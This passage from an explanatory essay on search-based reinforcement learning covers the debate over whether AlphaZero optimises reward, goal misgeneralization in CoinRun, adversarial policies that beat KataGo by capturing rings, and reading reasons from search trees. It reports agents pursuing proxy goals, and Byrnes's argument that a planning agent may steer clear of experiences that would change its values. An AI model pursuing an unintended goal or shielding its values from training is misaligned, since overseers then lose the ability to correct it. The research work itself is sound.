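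An observer who saw only these moves might conclude that the agent gets a bonus of 0.3 for going right. That would explain both choices, because right would then be worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 against 0.4 for left. But the explanation would fail if someone raised the search depth to 2 and the agent went left.

Search also reveals differences between agents that don't show up in a stored policy. The change that added 1 to both values in x left the soft-max probabilities the same in every state. But with a one-step search, the changed agent values left at 1.4 and goes left, while the original agent goes right.

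The influence of r_Q depends on the discount. At γ = 0.9, rewards beyond a ten-step search count for about 35% of their full weight, and those beyond a fifty-step search for about 0.5%. Board games usually have no discount, so the learned values keep their full weight until the search reaches the end of the game.

### Does AlphaZero optimise reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, disagree over this mixture of explicit reward and learned value. Their dispute grew out of Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that training an agent with reward does not generally make it aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

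On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training reinforces its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later discovers that pressing a button produces the reward directly, it would still have no particular motive to press it, because thoughts about reward played no part in the behaviour that training reinforced.

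Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model, such as REINFORCE and PPO. The essay also discusses value iteration, an algorithm that spreads the value of a distant reward back through every state that can lead to it. It finds a policy that maximises reward, but Turner argues that its guarantees don't apply to real agents, which cannot safely try everything. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that plans explicitly for reward, is a reward maximiser.

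Branwen objects that agents that plan are too important to treat as exceptions. In his view AlphaZero does optimise reward, since its search would converge on the true game tree if it ran long enough, with every line ending in a real win or loss. Errors in the network's estimates would then no longer affect the result. He describes the network as a cache that saves the search some work, and argues that adding a cache to a calculation doesn't change what it calculates. He also points out that Go programs with tree search give up territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. An agent rewarded for winning by any margin should play this way, while one pursuing territory for its own sake would not.

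Turner replied that AlphaZero as a whole still doesn't optimise reward in his sense. He would agree with Branwen if AlphaZero chose its moves mainly through a search that scored the ends of its branches by explicit reward. But its search mostly scores them with a learned evaluator, which may track something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces.

The depth derivation shows that part of this disagreement depends on how deep the tree goes. In chess and Go, every reward before the end of the game is zero, so until the tree reaches finished games, all the differences it finds between moves come from the network's estimates. After that, true results begin to replace those estimates. The same program can therefore fit Turner's description in the opening and Branwen's in the endgame. Branwen is right about the limit of ever deeper search, but that limit is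 far away because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states.

His evidence from Go supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. It makes territory an unlikely goal, but it cannot show whether the agent's goal is reward or winning, one of the correlates of reward that Turner lists, because the two always coincide in an ordinary game.

AlphaZero's search optimises the reward function in its model, as Branwen says, but this is not the same as seeking whatever signal the training process gives out, which is the tendency Turner's definition describes. A thought experiment shows the difference. Suppose an engineer changes the training program to reward losing, but leaves the network and the simulator alone. AlphaZero will keep choosing winning moves until further training changes the network, because its search doesn't use the training program. If the engineer also changes the simulator's scoring rule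 to reward losing, the search will steer towards defeat wherever it reaches the end of the game, while the network's estimates will still favour winning everywhere else.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, took a position between the two in the discussion of Turner's essay. He would have written the essay about a class of model-based agents that includes humans, and claimed only that they won't necessarily try to maximise reward. In an agent's early experience, he argues, completing the task and receiving the reward usually go together, so the agent may come to value either one or both. An agent that can plan may then avoid situations in which one happens without the other, much as a person may refuse an addictive drug because of the preferences it would create.

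Another participant answered that the task and the reward rarely match perfectly, so training would keep slightly favoring agents that pursued the reward itself. Byrnes replied that other features of training, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, could outweigh that slight advantage.

His argument requires an agent that can predict how experience will change its own values. A SAVE agent's simulator predicts blocks or game screens and does not represent the agent's training, so the agent cannot protect its values in this way. It can still avoid evidence by accident, because when its search steers away from an action, the agent does not experience that action's consequences. This happened with the overvalued state in Lin and colleagues' example.

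### When an agent learns a different goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can remain competent in a new setting while pursuing something other than the reward. One of their experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

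The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same return in training. The agent therefore had no basis in its experience for favouring either goal, and it learned the one that was easier for it. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, and the researchers reversed the ratio in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves, which had only been a means to the reward.

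Saying that this behaviour reflects a goal requires a way to distinguish it from confusion. Langosco and colleagues compare how well an agent's path is predicted by assuming that it is trying to maximise some reward and by assuming that it is following a fixed rule with no aim. They calculated a probability above 0.999 that an agent in a small grid was pursuing a goal when it kept navigating to where the goal used to be. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible rewards and becomes impractical in large environments. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, uses a simpler definition, under which the agent acts to maximise some other reward both in training and in the new setting, but its behaviour matches the intended reward only in training.

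The CoinRun agent also shows that an agent's values and its policy can suggest different goals. It was an actor-critic agent, so it learned both state values and a policy. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. Someone who looked only at the critic's values would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, even though the agent kept going past it and the reward was for getting the coin.

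These agents had no tree search, but their results suggest how adding one might change their behavior. An agent using a short search that scored future positions with this critic would presumably stop at the wall. With a perfect simulator, the true reward, and a search long enough to reach the coin, it would go for the coin. One training run could then produce three apparent goals: going right with the actor alone, reaching the wall with a short search, and getting the coin with a long one. Langosco and colleagues did not test this prediction.

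A longer search helps only if the model's reward is right. Some agents have to learn that reward too, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if it is systematically biased, a better model of the dynamics can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently for the wrong goal. In the depth derivation, r_M replaces r_Q as the search lengthens, whether or not r_M is the reward the designers intended.

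### Misjudgements that survive deep search

Go has provided a demanding test of Branwen's argument that search cancels out errors in the network. KataGo, a program trained in the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human when it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. The opponent otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

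| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the opponent | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even the lower end would be remarkable against such a strong program.

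In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The network misjudges positions with these rings, and averaging over many such positions in the tree doesn't remove the error, because averaging helps when errors are independent and these evaluations share the same one. The search can correct the error only by following a line of play as far as the capture, which it is unlikely to do while the alternatives all have high estimated values.

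Search helped somewhat. The attack's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, and the researchers found that agents that search are harder to exploit. This supports Branwen's reply to another participant in the dispute who cited the Go attacks, that agents without planning tend to be even more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in other researchers' attack on a copy of AlphaZero at about the same time, which won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% against a search of 800 simulations. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) reports that adding two meaningless moves to a position caused trivial mistakes in over 90% of attempts against networks alone and over 58% against searches of 50 simulations. Wang and colleagues consider those positions unrealistic, because the recorded moves imply that the program had just played badly.

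KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 simulations per move. After more training, the opponent won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, still by capturing rings. Leela Zero has the same weakness. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat both programs at 100,000 simulations.

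These games show why an implied reward is not always a goal. Suppose KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning with a certain move, but only 1% once the opponent has replied by capturing the ring. If we treat the opponent as part of the environment, the formula gives KataGo's move an implied reward of 0.98. It is much more plausible that KataGo is trying to win and has misjudged the position than that it values moves that expose its largest group to capture, as the reward would suggest if read as a goal.

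A strange desire and a false belief change the values in the same way, so the formula can't be used to distinguish them. If the agent searches, an engineer can test for the difference by extending the promising lines until they reach real outcomes and seeing whether the agent changes its choice. If it does, it was mistaken about the consequences, and the reward in its model is the better description of its aim. KataGo judges decisive positions more accurately when it searches more, which fits this explanation. An engineer can't run this test on the CoinRun agent, which has no model and no explicit reward to compare with its learned values.

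### Reading reasons from a search tree

An agent that searches before every action, like SIGMA in Towell's novel, seems to leave a written account of its reasons. Its search tree records which actions the agent simulated, how often it returned to each one, where each sequence of actions led and what score that sequence received. An engineer can use these records to rerun the final choice with one score changed and find out whether the decision depended on that score.

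The tree also shows how much of a decision rests on real rewards. In the worked example, the action "right" has a value of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 after three simulations. The first two numbers came from the network and the last from the simulator. For "left", both numbers in the average came from the network. An engineer could make the same breakdown for any search by recording how much of each return was reward and how much was the learned estimate at the end. This would roughly answer, for each move, the question that divides Turner and Branwen, but it would understate the network's influence, because the network also guides which lines the search explores.

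But the tree doesn't explain the scores. After two simulations, it shows that the agent prefers right because the network gave state y a value of 0.8. The reason for that value lies in the network's weights and training. In the games that KataGo lost, the tree would have shown thousands of lines with excellent scores and no sign of what the network had missed.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to recover AlphaZero's reasons for its choices in chess, and needed both the search tree and the network. From each tree they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected, and they assumed that some concept explained the preference. The chosen line might increase something desirable, such as piece activity, or avoid something undesirable, such as losing a piece. If the lines had similar scores and visit counts, the choice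 might have been arbitrary, so the researchers could exclude such cases.

They then looked for the concept in the network's internal activity. Each position produces a list of numbers z in a given layer. For a concept that the chosen line increases, the method finds a list of weights v, with as little total weight as possible, such that

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the lines compared. The product v · z acts as a score for how strongly the concept is present. For something that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality runs the other way.

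A list of weights that separates a few lines of play might not generalize to others, so Schut and colleagues checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because those concepts fitted positions from human games as well as those from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates were left.

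Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions for the surviving concepts, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture with the rook and continue attacking on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side. The search tree shows the moves that follow, but a grandmaster has to compare several such examples to work out what the plans have in common.

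The study is small, and its method can find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity. A pattern that accompanies a choice might also play no part in causing it. To check this, Schut and colleagues strengthened some known concepts inside the network, and AlphaZero's moves became more typical of them. They assume that AlphaZero's final aim is to get the best result, and their method recovers only the subgoals it pursues along the way in particular kinds of position.

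A tree can also mislead someone who reads it as a list of intentions. Because the tree policy also explores doubtful branches, a disastrous plan in the tree may be one the agent was ruling out. Omissions are harder to notice. If the network steers the search away from a move, the tree contains little or nothing about it, and an engineer cannot tell whether the agent had a good reason to ignore it.

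When an agent searches with a learned model, people may not be able to interpret the futures it predicts. TreeQN's tree, for example, shows that one future scored higher than another, but not what either would look like. Some networks also look ahead internally, so the score at a leaf may depend on continuations that aren't in the tree.
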